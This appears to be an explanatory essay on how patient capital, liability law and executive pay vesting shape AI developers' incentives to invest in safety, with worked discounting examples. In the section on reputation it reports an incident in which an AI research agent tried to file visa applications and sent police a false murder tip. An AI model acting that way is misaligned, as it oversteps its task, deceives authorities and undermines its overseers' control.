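# Patient capital and long-horizon incentive design for AI developers

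## What patient capital means and how AI developers are owned and financed

Patient capital is money from investors who can wait many years for a return and do not need to sell in the meantime. University endowments and sovereign wealth funds (investment funds owned by states) can supply it, but funds whose clients may ask for their money back next month mostly cannot. In long-horizon incentive design, a company's board and owners arrange pay, share rights and votes so that decision-makers gain or lose from what happens years later. A decision-maker's horizon is how far ahead those gains and losses reach. A chief executive who will sell every share next spring has a short horizon, regardless of their beliefs about the future.

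Both ideas are much older than AI, but they apply to the companies that build the most capable AI models because the worst harms critics fear, and much of the profit investors hope for, are still some years away. The leading American developers are Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, the rocket company that now includes Elon Musk's AI business, xAI.

### Costs now, benefits later

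Safety work makes an awkward investment. The developer pays for it at once, in salaries, computing time and delayed product launches, while the benefit is largely an accident that fails to happen, perhaps many years on. To compare sums that fall at different dates, accountants and investors convert each into its present value:

present value = V / (1 + r)^t

Here V is the future sum, t is the number of years until it arrives, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return that the company or its investors demand for waiting.

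Suppose that a developer can spend $10 million today on testing that will spare it a loss of $20 million in ten years. At a discount rate of 5%, avoiding that loss is worth about $12.3 million today, and the testing pays. At 15% it is worth about $4.9 million, and a manager who follows the arithmetic will refuse. The answer flips at a rate of roughly 7.2%. The danger is identical in both cases; only the price of waiting differs. (If the loss is uncertain, V is its size multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of losing $200 million gives the same result.)

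A high discount rate can be reasonable, because people who put money into a risky company could have put it elsewhere and want compensation. Short-termism is the narrower practice of giving up value in later years to improve results or the share price now. In the example, the manager who faces a 5% rate is short-termist if he cancels the testing, which is worth its cost at that rate, because spending $10 million would reduce the quarter's profit.

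The formula also leaves out the manager's own position. An executive who will leave and sell their shares in year four personally bears none of a loss in year ten, whatever the discount rate. Rules on pay address this problem. Patient investors address a different one by demanding a lower return for waiting and putting less pressure on managers for quick results.

### Is short-termism real?

Economists and lawyers have argued for decades about whether companies sacrifice long-term value for short-term results. The best-known evidence that they do comes from *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), for which John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project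 for the same reason, even if it meant a small sacrifice in value. Safety research that isn't tied to a product looks very much like discretionary spending. But the executives were answering hypothetical questions, and the loss of value from such delays may indeed be small.

Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, doubts that such behaviour seriously harms the economy. In *Missing the Target* (2022) he argues that if stock markets punished long-term investment across the economy, spending on research and development should have fallen, but it rose. Investors have also paid high prices for technology companies with little profit, and cash that one company returns to its shareholders can finance another company's projects. Roe and Graham and colleagues may both be right, because Graham and colleagues asked about single firms while Roe writes about the whole economy.

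AI developers so far look more like Roe's examples. *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Irish Times just before Anthropic's first day of trading, predicted that the company would spend its first years on the market asking shareholders for patience while it burned billions of dollars. Investors still bought the shares, at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. They seem willing to wait for profit, but it is harder to tell from the share price whether they would wait longer for the sake of safety.

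### Who owns the leading developers

Alphabet and Meta have been publicly traded for many years and can fund AI from the profits of their large advertising businesses. Both have dual-class shares, a structure that typically gives founders and other insiders 10 or even 20 votes per share, while ordinary shares carry one. Fortune (2026) reported that companies tend to pitch this structure as a way for founders to focus on a longer-term vision, while critics think it makes founders less accountable. Both can be true, because a founder whom nobody can remove can plan decades ahead but can also ignore warnings for that long.

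SpaceX has taken founder control further. It acquired xAI in February 2026 and listed on Nasdaq on 12 June, raising some $75 billion in what was then the largest initial public offering in history, as Ruwitch reported in *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market* (2026). Its Class A shares carry one vote and its Class B shares ten. SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the offering, nearly all of them through Class B shares, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed nine days before the listing. Class B holders also elect a majority of the board by themselves. Outside shareholders who think SpaceX is reckless with AI can complain or sell their shares, but they have no prospect of winning a vote that Musk opposes.

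Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, joined the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that the offering raised about $93.5 billion at $83 a share, of which about $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. The company also sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price to seven chip and cloud companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. These are strategic investors, meaning companies that take a stake in a developer and also supply it, buy from it or compete with it. Their interests differ from those of a pension fund.

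Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The duty does not specify how much weight each should get, so much depends on who picks the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the unusual arrangement of five share classes that the company uses for this.

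| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (ordinary) | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| N (non-voting) | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires; generally becomes Class A when the holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer | Yes, the same as Class A |
| F (founders') | A company whose members are the seven co-founders; a single share | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | None |
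| T (trust's) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; no general vote | None |
| E (employees') | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees whom Anthropic describes as financially disinterested, with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter's summary of the final prospectus, the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote decides the other three. The founders' share carries 50.1% of that vote, so the founders can fill those three seats even if every other shareholder objects, but they cannot fill the four that the trust elects.

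Voting power at Anthropic is thus almost completely separate from economic ownership. Members of the public who bought Class A shares have a claim on profits but very little say. By Zinner's figures, Amazon and Google held 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock after the offering, but their Class N shares carry no general vote. The founders' 50.1% is fixed, so Anthropic can sell new shares without diluting it. On paper, this shields the company's decisions from impatient shareholders about as thoroughly as Musk's Class B shares do at SpaceX, though most of Anthropic's board answers to trustees rather than a founder.

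OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still a private company in December 2026. In June, when it was valued at $852 billion, it confirmed that it had begun the process of going public, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that by the start of December the company had moved the listing to the first half of 2027. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, and a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints its directors and can replace them at any time. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, after a reorganisation in October 2025 the foundation held 26%, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors 47%. OpenAI has raised money since then, so those percentages will have shifted.

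### How much patience the developers need

A shareholder without votes can still refuse to buy new shares, and AI developers sell a great many. Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, total roughly $900 billion over a long period, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Zinner estimates that the company kept about $117 billion from the November share sales after fees. That is enough for the first year's payments, or about an eighth of the total. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or further share sales.

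Before it listed, Anthropic raised this kind of money privately, including $65 billion in a single round in May 2026. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, helped lead one of its private rounds with the asset manager Capital Group and the investment firms Coatue, D1 Capital Partners, ICONIQ and XN. Coatue and D1 run hedge funds, which are not usually known for patience. A developer's backers can therefore include both owners who might hold their shares for a generation and others who may want to sell soon after a listing allows it.

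OpenAI's autumn fundraising shows how quickly investors' patience can run short when the price is high. In September, the company sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Demand fell short, and it cut the target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion of this by 1 December, and that investors were questioning its valuation and its need for cash. These investors could not dismiss OpenAI's directors, but they could decline to invest. A board that needs their money next year has reason to consider their wishes now, including when they would like to see a profit.

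### Who can change the incentives

The pay committee, the group of directors that sets executives' compensation, has the most direct power over how far ahead executives plan. It decides when promised shares vest, or become the executive's own, and how long the executive must then hold them. It can also defer part of a bonus for years, reclaim pay after a disaster, or make an award depend on safety. A private company's board can do all of this as readily as a listed company's. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to set executives' pay, but it exempts "controlled" companies, in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, from this and several other governance rules. Both SpaceX and Anthropic count as controlled companies, and SpaceX told investors that it intended to rely on such exemptions.

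Asset owners, such as pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and endowments, hire asset managers to invest their money. Either can vote shares, press a board in private or in public, or sell. Where founders hold most of the votes, investors probably have the most leverage before they buy, when the developer still needs their money and they can ask for terms.

Stock exchanges decide which share structures to allow and what to require of a listed company's board. Their rules do not apply to OpenAI until it lists. Exchanges also compete for large listings, which discourages them from setting strict rules.

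Regulators and legislators can impose rules on companies that would never adopt them voluntarily. Securities regulators decide what listed companies must disclose about pay and control, and lawmakers can dictate the terms of pay, as some have done for banks. Officials with narrower authority sometimes matter as much. OpenAI, for example, completed its 2025 reorganisation only after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states.

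### Two tests

Anyone who proposes one of these instruments for an AI developer should explain whether it would lengthen the time horizon of the people who make the decisions. Making executives wait five years to sell their shares may do so. It may also have little effect if the executives can borrow against the shares in the meantime, or if the main decision-maker is a founder who is already too rich for the wait to matter.

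A longer horizon does not necessarily reduce harm to people who own no part of the company. Suppose that only $4 million of the $20 million loss in the earlier example would fall on the developer. The other $16 million would fall on everybody else, a cost that economists call an externality. Even a perfectly patient developer, with a discount rate of zero so that a dollar in ten years counts as much as a dollar today, would refuse to spend $10 million on testing to avoid a $4 million loss, although avoiding the full loss would be worth $20 million to society as a whole. Patience can even make outsiders worse off, because an investor who will wait ten years for a profit can fund ten years of testing or ten years of building larger models faster than anyone can test them.

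## Deciding whether the problem is a short horizon or harm to outsiders

Patience can correct a board's neglect of the company's own later losses, but not its neglect of harm to outsiders. Two thought experiments help to tell which lies behind a refusal to pay for a safety measure. If the board would pay were the loss coming next month rather than in ten years, its horizon is too short. If it would pay only were the company to bear the whole loss, still ten years away, the problem is an externality. Many real risks involve some of each. A chatbot that gives business customers bad advice will mostly hurt its developer, which will lose those customers, whereas a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon will mostly hurt people who have never dealt with the company.

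### A worked example

All the figures here are assumptions. A developer is worth $1.5 trillion, roughly the value that investors put on Anthropic in November 2026. A safety measure would cut the chance of a catastrophe ten years away by 0.05 percentage points, or one in two thousand. The catastrophe would destroy the company and cost outsiders $20 trillion. The value of the measure is the cut in probability multiplied by the loss, converted to present value:

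- to shareholders at a 15% discount rate: 0.0005 × $1.5 trillion / 1.15^10 ≈ $0.19 billion
- to shareholders at 3%: 0.0005 × $1.5 trillion / 1.03^10 ≈ $0.56 billion
- to everyone at 3%: 0.0005 × $21.5 trillion / 1.03^10 ≈ $8.0 billion

Patience triples what the measure is worth to shareholders, and still leaves it at 7% of what the measure is worth to everyone.

The relevant remedy then depends on the measure's cost. At $100 million, even impatient owners should want it. At $400 million, only patient owners would pay, so an instrument that lengthens horizons could change the decision. At $2 billion, neither group would pay, although society would get back four times the cost.

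Nobody knows the true inputs, so it helps to see which of them matter. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Assumption changed | To shareholders at 15% | To shareholders at 3% | To everyone at 3% | Shareholders' part of the total at 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0.19 billion | $0.56 billion | $8.0 billion | 7% |
| Catastrophe two years away | $0.57 billion | $0.71 billion | $10.1 billion | 7% |
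| Catastrophe thirty years away | $0.01 billion | $0.31 billion | $4.4 billion | 7% |
| Developer worth $150 billion | $0.02 billion | $0.06 billion | $7.5 billion | 0.7% |
| Outsiders lose $100 billion | $0.19 billion | $0.56 billion | $0.6 billion | 94% |
| Outsiders lose $1,000 trillion | $0.19 billion | $0.56 billion | $373 billion | 0.15% |

Patience multiplies the private incentive by about 27 for a loss thirty years off, but adds only a quarter for one two years off. The last column depends only on the size of the company's loss relative to everyone's, not on the date or the size of the cut in probability. If the developer would be worth $6 trillion by year ten, for instance, shareholders would bear about 23% of the total loss.

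The bottom row stands for something close to the end of civilisation, and even that row probably overstates the private incentive. If a catastrophe left no one alive, there would be nobody to sue or to pay damages. It would also wipe out every other investment, so the risk gives an investor no reason to prefer another company's shares to the developer's. A purely financial investor could rationally value the measure at nothing, though the same person would presumably pay something to stay alive. Before its listing, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Investors who read this learned of the danger but had no obvious way to reflect it in the share price.

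### Why shareholders' losses stop at the value of the company

Limited liability puts a low ceiling on private losses. Shareholders can lose what they invested, but they owe nothing further if the company cannot pay its debts. If an accident left Anthropic unable to compensate the victims, someone who bought a share at $83 could lose only that $83, and the victims could not claim that person's house.

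Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court's judgment can take no more from a defendant who has nothing left. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes it formally. A person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if it cost only $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The utility may build the plant when nobody should, and may then spend too little on safety.

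The second effect has a simple form when the company is indifferent to risk. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the total harm. Society does best if the company minimises

x + p(x) · L

but a company with assets y smaller than L will minimise

x + p(x) · y

A perfectly patient developer stops spending on safety when another dollar would reduce its own expected losses by less than a dollar. At that point, another dollar would still save society L/y dollars, where L is society's total loss and y is the developer's own loss. In the worked example, L is $21.5 trillion, including the company's own destruction, and y is $1.5 trillion, so the developer would stop when each further dollar would still prevent about $14 of expected harm.

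Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Shavell found the shortage of care less severe under negligence, because a company that meets the standard escapes liability. That can justify the expense of taking care even to a company that could never pay the full damages. Under strict liability, care only makes it less likely that the company will have to pay. This is a problem for the many campaigners who want strict liability for AI developers because the potential harm is so large.

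### Reputation and early warnings

Developers have reasons to avoid accidents even if no court orders them to pay, because customers leave, regulators intervene and staff resign. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its filing to risks. The company told investors in the filing that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could hurt its business, even if its own models were not at fault.

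Damage to a developer's reputation cannot make shareholders lose more than the company is worth, since it is only one way a company loses its value. But it can make part of the loss come sooner. If small accidents come before large ones, and customers punish the small ones, a careless developer loses business within months and even an impatient board has to respond.

A modest test came in the autumn of 2026. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) describes how an Anthropic research agent tried to fill in State Department visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Little harm followed, but Anthropic informed the governments concerned only months later, apparently because it had just found the incidents in old logs. The White House ordered frontier developers to disclose such cases immediately. Investors still bought Anthropic's shares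 six weeks later, so any damage to the company's reputation did not prevent the sale.

When one developer's accident damages all developers, each also has less to gain from its own caution. It pays for all of its safety work, shares the benefit with its rivals, and may still be harmed by a rival's mistake. That gives a careful developer a reason to want rules that bind the whole industry.

### Owners who hold the whole market

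A more ambitious reply is that many shareholders' interests overlap with those of outsiders. A universal owner is an investor so large and diversified that it owns a share of the whole economy, and large pension funds and some sovereign wealth funds come close. If an AI developer wrecks the payment system, such an owner loses money on banks, shops and airlines as well as on the developer.

*Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (Armour and Gordon, 2014) gives the example of a bank with $1 million of equity. Its manager owns half, and diversified investors own the other half along with $100 million of shares in other companies. The manager can adopt a strategy with a 90% chance of gaining $333,000 and a 10% chance of destroying the bank. On average the bank's shareholders gain $200,000, of which the manager gets $100,000. But if the bank's failure would reduce the value of the whole market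 by 10%, the diversified investors face an expected loss of $1 million on their other shares. After their $100,000 gain on the bank, they are $900,000 worse off on average.

Selling the bank's shares would not protect diversified owners. They would still suffer the market crash and give up their part of the gain, so they would lose the full $1 million. The bank's share price would rise when the bank adopted the strategy, because the price reflects the bank's own prospects and not the damage to other firms. Diversified owners therefore have to change what the bank does, usually by voting or persuading the directors.

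Suppose that, in the worked example, $5 trillion of the outsiders' $20 trillion loss would fall on other listed companies. An owner with an equal fraction of every listed company, including the developer, would count $6.5 trillion of the $21.5 trillion total, or 30%, compared with 7% for someone who owned only the developer. That is a large improvement, but most of the remaining loss is deaths, lost wages and damage to people who own no shares.

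Legal scholars have drawn different practical conclusions. Gordon (2022) argues in *Systematic Stewardship* that broadly diversified index funds should use their votes and their pressure on companies to address risks to the whole market rather than the performance of single firms. Enriques and Romano would have company law use the influence of diversified owners only in "central" firms, whose failures can spread through the economy, and leave other firms to maximise their own value. A leading AI developer seems likely to count as central.

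Universal owners have little power over these developers. In *The Future of Disclosure*, Coffee (2021) expects universal owners to resist companies that impose costs on the rest of the market, but notes that undiversified investors, such as hedge funds, have a different perspective. Founders with most of their wealth in one company are even less diversified, and they hold the votes at SpaceX, Meta and, to some extent, Anthropic. Armour and Gordon cite research that found banks with a controlling shareholder took more risks before the 2008 financial crisis.

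A universal owner also gains if AI raises profits across its portfolio, and it probably owns shares in the companies that sell chips and data centres to developers. If it expects those gains to exceed the losses from accidents, it will want faster development. A wide portfolio makes an investor count more of the consequences, good and bad, but only those that affect the value of its shares.

### Making the developer pay

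Liability can turn harm to outsiders into a cost to the company, which gives patient owners more reason than impatient ones to prevent it. Suppose that a smaller disaster in ten years would cost outsiders $500 billion but leave the developer unharmed, and that a safety measure again cuts its probability by 0.05 percentage points. If nobody can sue and customers do not care, the measure is worth nothing to shareholders at any discount rate. If the developer must pay in full, the measure is worth about $62 million to impatient shareholders, who discount at 15%, and three times as much, $186 million, to patient ones, who discount at 3%.

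American law does not yet make AI developers pay for all the harm their systems cause. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that courts have few precedents on whether the developer or the customer who gave the instructions should pay when an AI agent causes damage. A victim must usually also prove negligence. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants liability to play a much larger role, doubts that many could. He explains in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that the victim would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that courts do not count "not building the system" as one.

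Some losses fall outside accident law. Armour and Gordon note that courts generally do not award damages for purely financial harm, and that faulty software is likely to cause such harm. A shop that loses a week's sales because an AI agent disabled a payment network may have no claim.

Strict liability would remove the need to prove negligence. Courts already apply it to people who keep tigers or blast rock with dynamite. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill that would extend it to frontier developers. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets the threshold for such harm at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over twelve months. The bill covers general-purpose models that took more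 than 10^26 computing operations to train and are powerful enough to cause harm on that scale. It would exempt businesses that only use the models, and void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's liability. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years.

Such a law could do a lot to strengthen the incentive to prevent damage between $1 billion and the value of the company, because a large developer could pay for it. It would add almost nothing to the incentive to prevent the $20 trillion catastrophe, since shareholders would lose everything anyway. The institute's summary lists no requirement to carry insurance or hold a minimum of assets, the usual ways to deal with a defendant who cannot pay.

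Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. Courts could instead charge developers for that risk in advance by adding punitive damages to smaller accidents that have the same underlying causes. A 0.05% chance of $20 trillion in harm is an expected loss of $10 billion. If the smaller accident had a 50% chance of happening, a court would have to award $20 billion for the developer to pay that much on average. At 1%, the award would be $1 trillion. At 0.1%, it would be $10 trillion, far more than the developer is worth, and the judgment-proof problem would return.

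Weil's punitive damages scheme depends on small accidents being fairly common before a large one. He concedes this, and also that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without doing much to prevent the large one. The damages formula would therefore need to give heavy weight to how closely the small accidents are linked to the large one, which nobody yet knows how to measure well. The law would also have to change, because punitive damages currently require malicious or reckless conduct, and no court has based them on harm that never happened.

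Compulsory insurance might solve part of this problem. Weil proposes requiring developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities grow, so that a company could train or release a system only after an insurer had agreed to a price. The premium would also be due this year, even if the accident is ten years away, so an impatient manager would notice the risk in the current budget.

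Shavell had already pointed out that a company that could not pay the full damages has little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily, because much of the premium would cover losses it would never have borne. Requiring insurance helps if the insurer can observe how careful the company is and charge accordingly, but otherwise it may make the company less careful. A utility with $200 million of its own money at stake might train its staff well, but it might not bother if it had a $1 billion policy with a fixed premium. Insurers of AI developers would have to judge training methods and safety tests that the developers themselves are still working out.

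Insurers have so far been retreating from covering AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions for AI are spreading through ordinary business liability policies. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants government to help build a proper market. Anthropic warned that losses from a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) notes that the company's insurance did not fully cover even a much smaller loss, its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

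Liability nevertheless has unusually broad political support. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, prefer existing liability law to new safety rules. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced a bill in Congress that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with both civil and criminal penalties. Criminal penalties matter for the judgment-proof problem because, as Shavell observed, prison can deter people who don't have enough money left to cover the harm. Rules that reclaim executives' pay also penalize individuals, but only financially. Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might encourage developers to move into their customers'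 lines of business.

Scholars who think liability is useful still disagree about how much to rely on it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues against Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators can act. Weil has a good case for accidents that a company can survive and pay for. Rules that apply beforehand seem necessary for accidents that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue. These rules also have limits, because a regulator has to know what to require, and a company that complies still does not pay for the remaining risk.

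### Patient money and the race

Until developers bear more of the harm, patience can make matters worse. Suppose a developer can spend $10 billion on a larger model that will bring in $30 billion in ten years but also raise the chance of the $20 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. (These figures are again assumptions, and they leave out any gains to the model's users.) At a 15% discount rate, the future income is worth $7.4 billion today, less than the model costs, so the developer does not build it and outsiders happen to avoid the added risk. At 3%, the income is worth $22.3 billion. After the construction cost and $1.1 billion for the added risk to the company itself, shareholders gain $11.2 billion, while outsiders bear an expected loss of $14.9 billion.

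Patient investors place more value on all later profit, including profit from winning a race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's central plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. He says the company had $131 billion on hand and did not intend to slow down alone. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic warned investors that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position. An investor willing to wait decades might see all this as a good reason to buy Anthropic's shares.

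Defenders of patient capital can reply that a company short of cash is more dangerous, because it has to release products early to satisfy its backers, while a company with years of funding can at least afford to stop. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*). The newly raised money may have made the delay easier. But a company that pauses alone risks losing customers to rivals that carry on, so even a patient developer has a reason to want the checks to be mandatory.

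## Setting how long executives must wait to sell their shares

A pay committee can lengthen an executive's horizon by paying mostly in shares and restricting when the executive may sell them. It has to choose between shares and options, set a vesting schedule, decide whether the executive must keep the shares after they vest and after leaving the job, and settle what exceptions to allow. A generous exception can undo a strict schedule, so it makes sense to judge the terms together.

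### Shares or options

An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed now. Suppose a company's shares trade at $83 and its chief executive holds options to buy at that price. A gamble has an even chance of raising the share price to $123 or cutting it to $33. Shareholders would lose $5 a share on average, but each option would pay $40 if the gamble succeeded and nothing if it failed, for an average gain of $20. An executive who cared only about the value of their shares would turn the gamble down.

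Shares therefore look safer than options when the concern is a rare but very large loss. Many technology companies grant restricted stock units (RSUs), promises to deliver shares once the employee meets certain conditions. Options granted when the share price was far lower behave much like shares, because their holder has almost as much to lose.

### Measuring the wait

Gopalan, Milbourn and colleagues (2012), in *The Optimal Duration of Executive Compensation*, introduced a single figure for how long executives wait. Pay duration is the average vesting period of an executive's pay, weighted by the value of each part:

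pay duration = (P1 × t1 + P2 × t2 + ...) / (P1 + P2 + ...)

Each P is one part of the year's pay, and each t is the number of years until that part vests. Salary and the annual bonus have a t of zero. If the executive must also hold shares after vesting, t should be the number of years until the executive may first sell them.

Take an executive who receives $2 million in cash and $16 million in shares:

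- with equal yearly vesting over four years: (2 × 0 + 4 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 4 × 3 + 4 × 4) / 18 ≈ 2.2 years
- with a ban on all sales until year ten: (2 × 0 + 16 × 10) / 18 ≈ 8.9 years

Even the lower figure is long by past standards. Gopalan and colleagues found that pay took an average of 1.44 years to vest for American chief executives and 1.22 years for all the executives in their sample, which covered 2006 to 2009. Most share and option awards took three to five years to vest, but cash pay and gradual vesting lowered the averages.

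The basic measure of pay duration covers a single year's pay and leaves out what the executive already owns. A founder with billions of dollars in shares could have a very long pay duration because of a ten-year award, yet still be able to sell almost all of their holdings immediately.

### What executives do when their shares vest

Gopalan and colleagues found that companies whose chief executives' pay vests sooner tend to have higher abnormal accruals, which are accounting entries that bring forward profit from later years. Short vesting may not be the cause, because boards choose the vesting period, and risky companies may have both short vesting and erratic accounts. The link became stronger when the researchers corrected for this statistically, but such corrections depend on assumptions that nobody can fully check.

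Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, separated cause from effect better by counting the shares and options due to vest in each quarter. A chief executive's temptation to push up this quarter's share price depends on the value of the shares they expect to sell this quarter, rather than on everything they own. Actual sales are a poor guide to that temptation, because bad news inside the company might lead the executive both to sell and to cut investment. Vesting is a better guide because boards had mostly set the dates several years before, when they could hardly have known the company's prospects for that quarter.

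In quarters when the amount of equity vesting was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold $140,000 more equity, 16% above the average. Growth in research and capital spending fell by an annualised 0.2% of the company's total assets, or 11% of the average investment rate. Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic earnings forecasts in those quarters, and executives concentrated their sales in the days just after the forecasts.

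The cuts might have been sensible. If chief executives generally overinvest, some attention to the share price could reduce waste. Edmans and colleagues saw no sign of a wider efficiency drive, since costs and sales growth did not change, but they could observe only how much companies invested, not whether each project was worthwhile. Boards might also have timed vesting for quarters when they expected few good projects. The result held when the researchers used only awards at least two years old, which makes that explanation less likely. The effect was generally weaker at companies with more large shareholders, who have reason to look past one quarter's earnings. This is some evidence that patient owners and longer vesting can partly substitute for each other.

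In a follow-up paper on the question of waste, *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, Edmans (2019) acknowledges that it is hard to show that an action erodes long-term value. The paper looked at share buybacks and takeovers because researchers can follow the share price for years afterwards. Both were more common when more of the chief executive's equity vested, and poor long-term returns tended to follow.

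Tomislav Ladika and Zacharias Sautner used a change in accounting rules to test the same idea. The new standard, FAS 123-R, required American companies to deduct the cost of options from their reported profits. Companies could avoid part of the charge by letting existing options vest before the rule applied to them, and hundreds did. The date the rule took effect depended on when a company's financial year ended, which has little to do with its investment prospects. After their options vested early, chief executives cut investment, reported higher short-term earnings and later sold more shares. This was a one-off event that removed waits boards had already imposed, so it is stronger evidence of the danger of shortening a vesting period than of the benefit of extending one to ten years.

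Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal compared companies where shareholder proposals for longer-term executive pay narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed. A proposal that gets 50.5% of the vote probably comes from much the same sort of company as one that gets 49.5%, so the result of a close vote is almost random. Companies where the proposals passed went on to perform better and invest more in innovation and in relations with employees and other stakeholders. We can learn little from this method about companies where votes are never close, such as SpaceX under Musk's control.

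The studies all found that vesting dates influence decisions, but they measured investment, profits and share prices, not accidents. An AI developer's research and capital spending pays for both safety testing and the data centres that train larger models. An executive who cut both before a vesting date would be short-termist, but outsiders might be no worse off.

Longer vesting also affects how much risk an executive will take. In the model of Gopalan and colleagues, shareholders want a project that is both long and risky. A cautious executive picks a long, safe project if given only long-term pay and a short, risky one if given only short-term pay, so shareholders do best with a mix. People who would be harmed by the developer's accidents might prefer that the executive avoid risk, and so might want a longer wait than shareholders would choose.

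### Holding shares after vesting and after leaving

Employees who leave before their shares vest lose them. During a holding period, employees own their shares and keep them if they leave, but they can't sell them yet, so they lose money if the price falls. A board that wants executives to think about year ten can therefore require them to hold shares until then without requiring them to stay at the company that long.

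In *Paying for Long-Term Performance* (2010), Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried propose using fixed dates to determine when executives may sell their shares. Executives would have to keep their shares for a set number of years after vesting, and could then sell them only gradually. A further cap would limit the fraction of their total holdings they could sell in any one year. Spreading out the sales makes the share price in any one week matter less to the executive.

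In *Reforming Executive Compensation* (2009), Sanjai Bhagat and Roberta Romano propose that all incentive pay consist of restricted shares and options that executives cannot sell or exercise until two to four years after they leave. Bebchuk and Fried object to tying the date to departure, because an executive who expects the share price to fall would then have a reason to resign and start the waiting period. The delay reduces that incentive but does not remove it.

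Suppose an executive receives shares today and leaves in year four, and a decision made now causes an accident in year ten. Under Bhagat and Romano's rule, the executive could sell between years six and eight and avoid the loss. A ban on selling until year ten would leave the executive still holding the shares when the accident happens. But for a chief executive who stays fifteen years, Bhagat and Romano's rule lasts longer than the ten-year ban.

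*CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism* (Iván Marinovic and Felipe Varas, 2019) models a chief executive who works harder when pay depends on performance but can also inflate that performance in ways that later hurt the company. The best contract for shareholders defers pay, but more of it vests as the executive approaches retirement, and the manipulation gets worse in the final years. Shareholders accept some manipulation because eliminating it would weaken the executive's incentive to work or make deferring pay more expensive. When other people bear most of the later harm, shareholders will accept too much manipulation.

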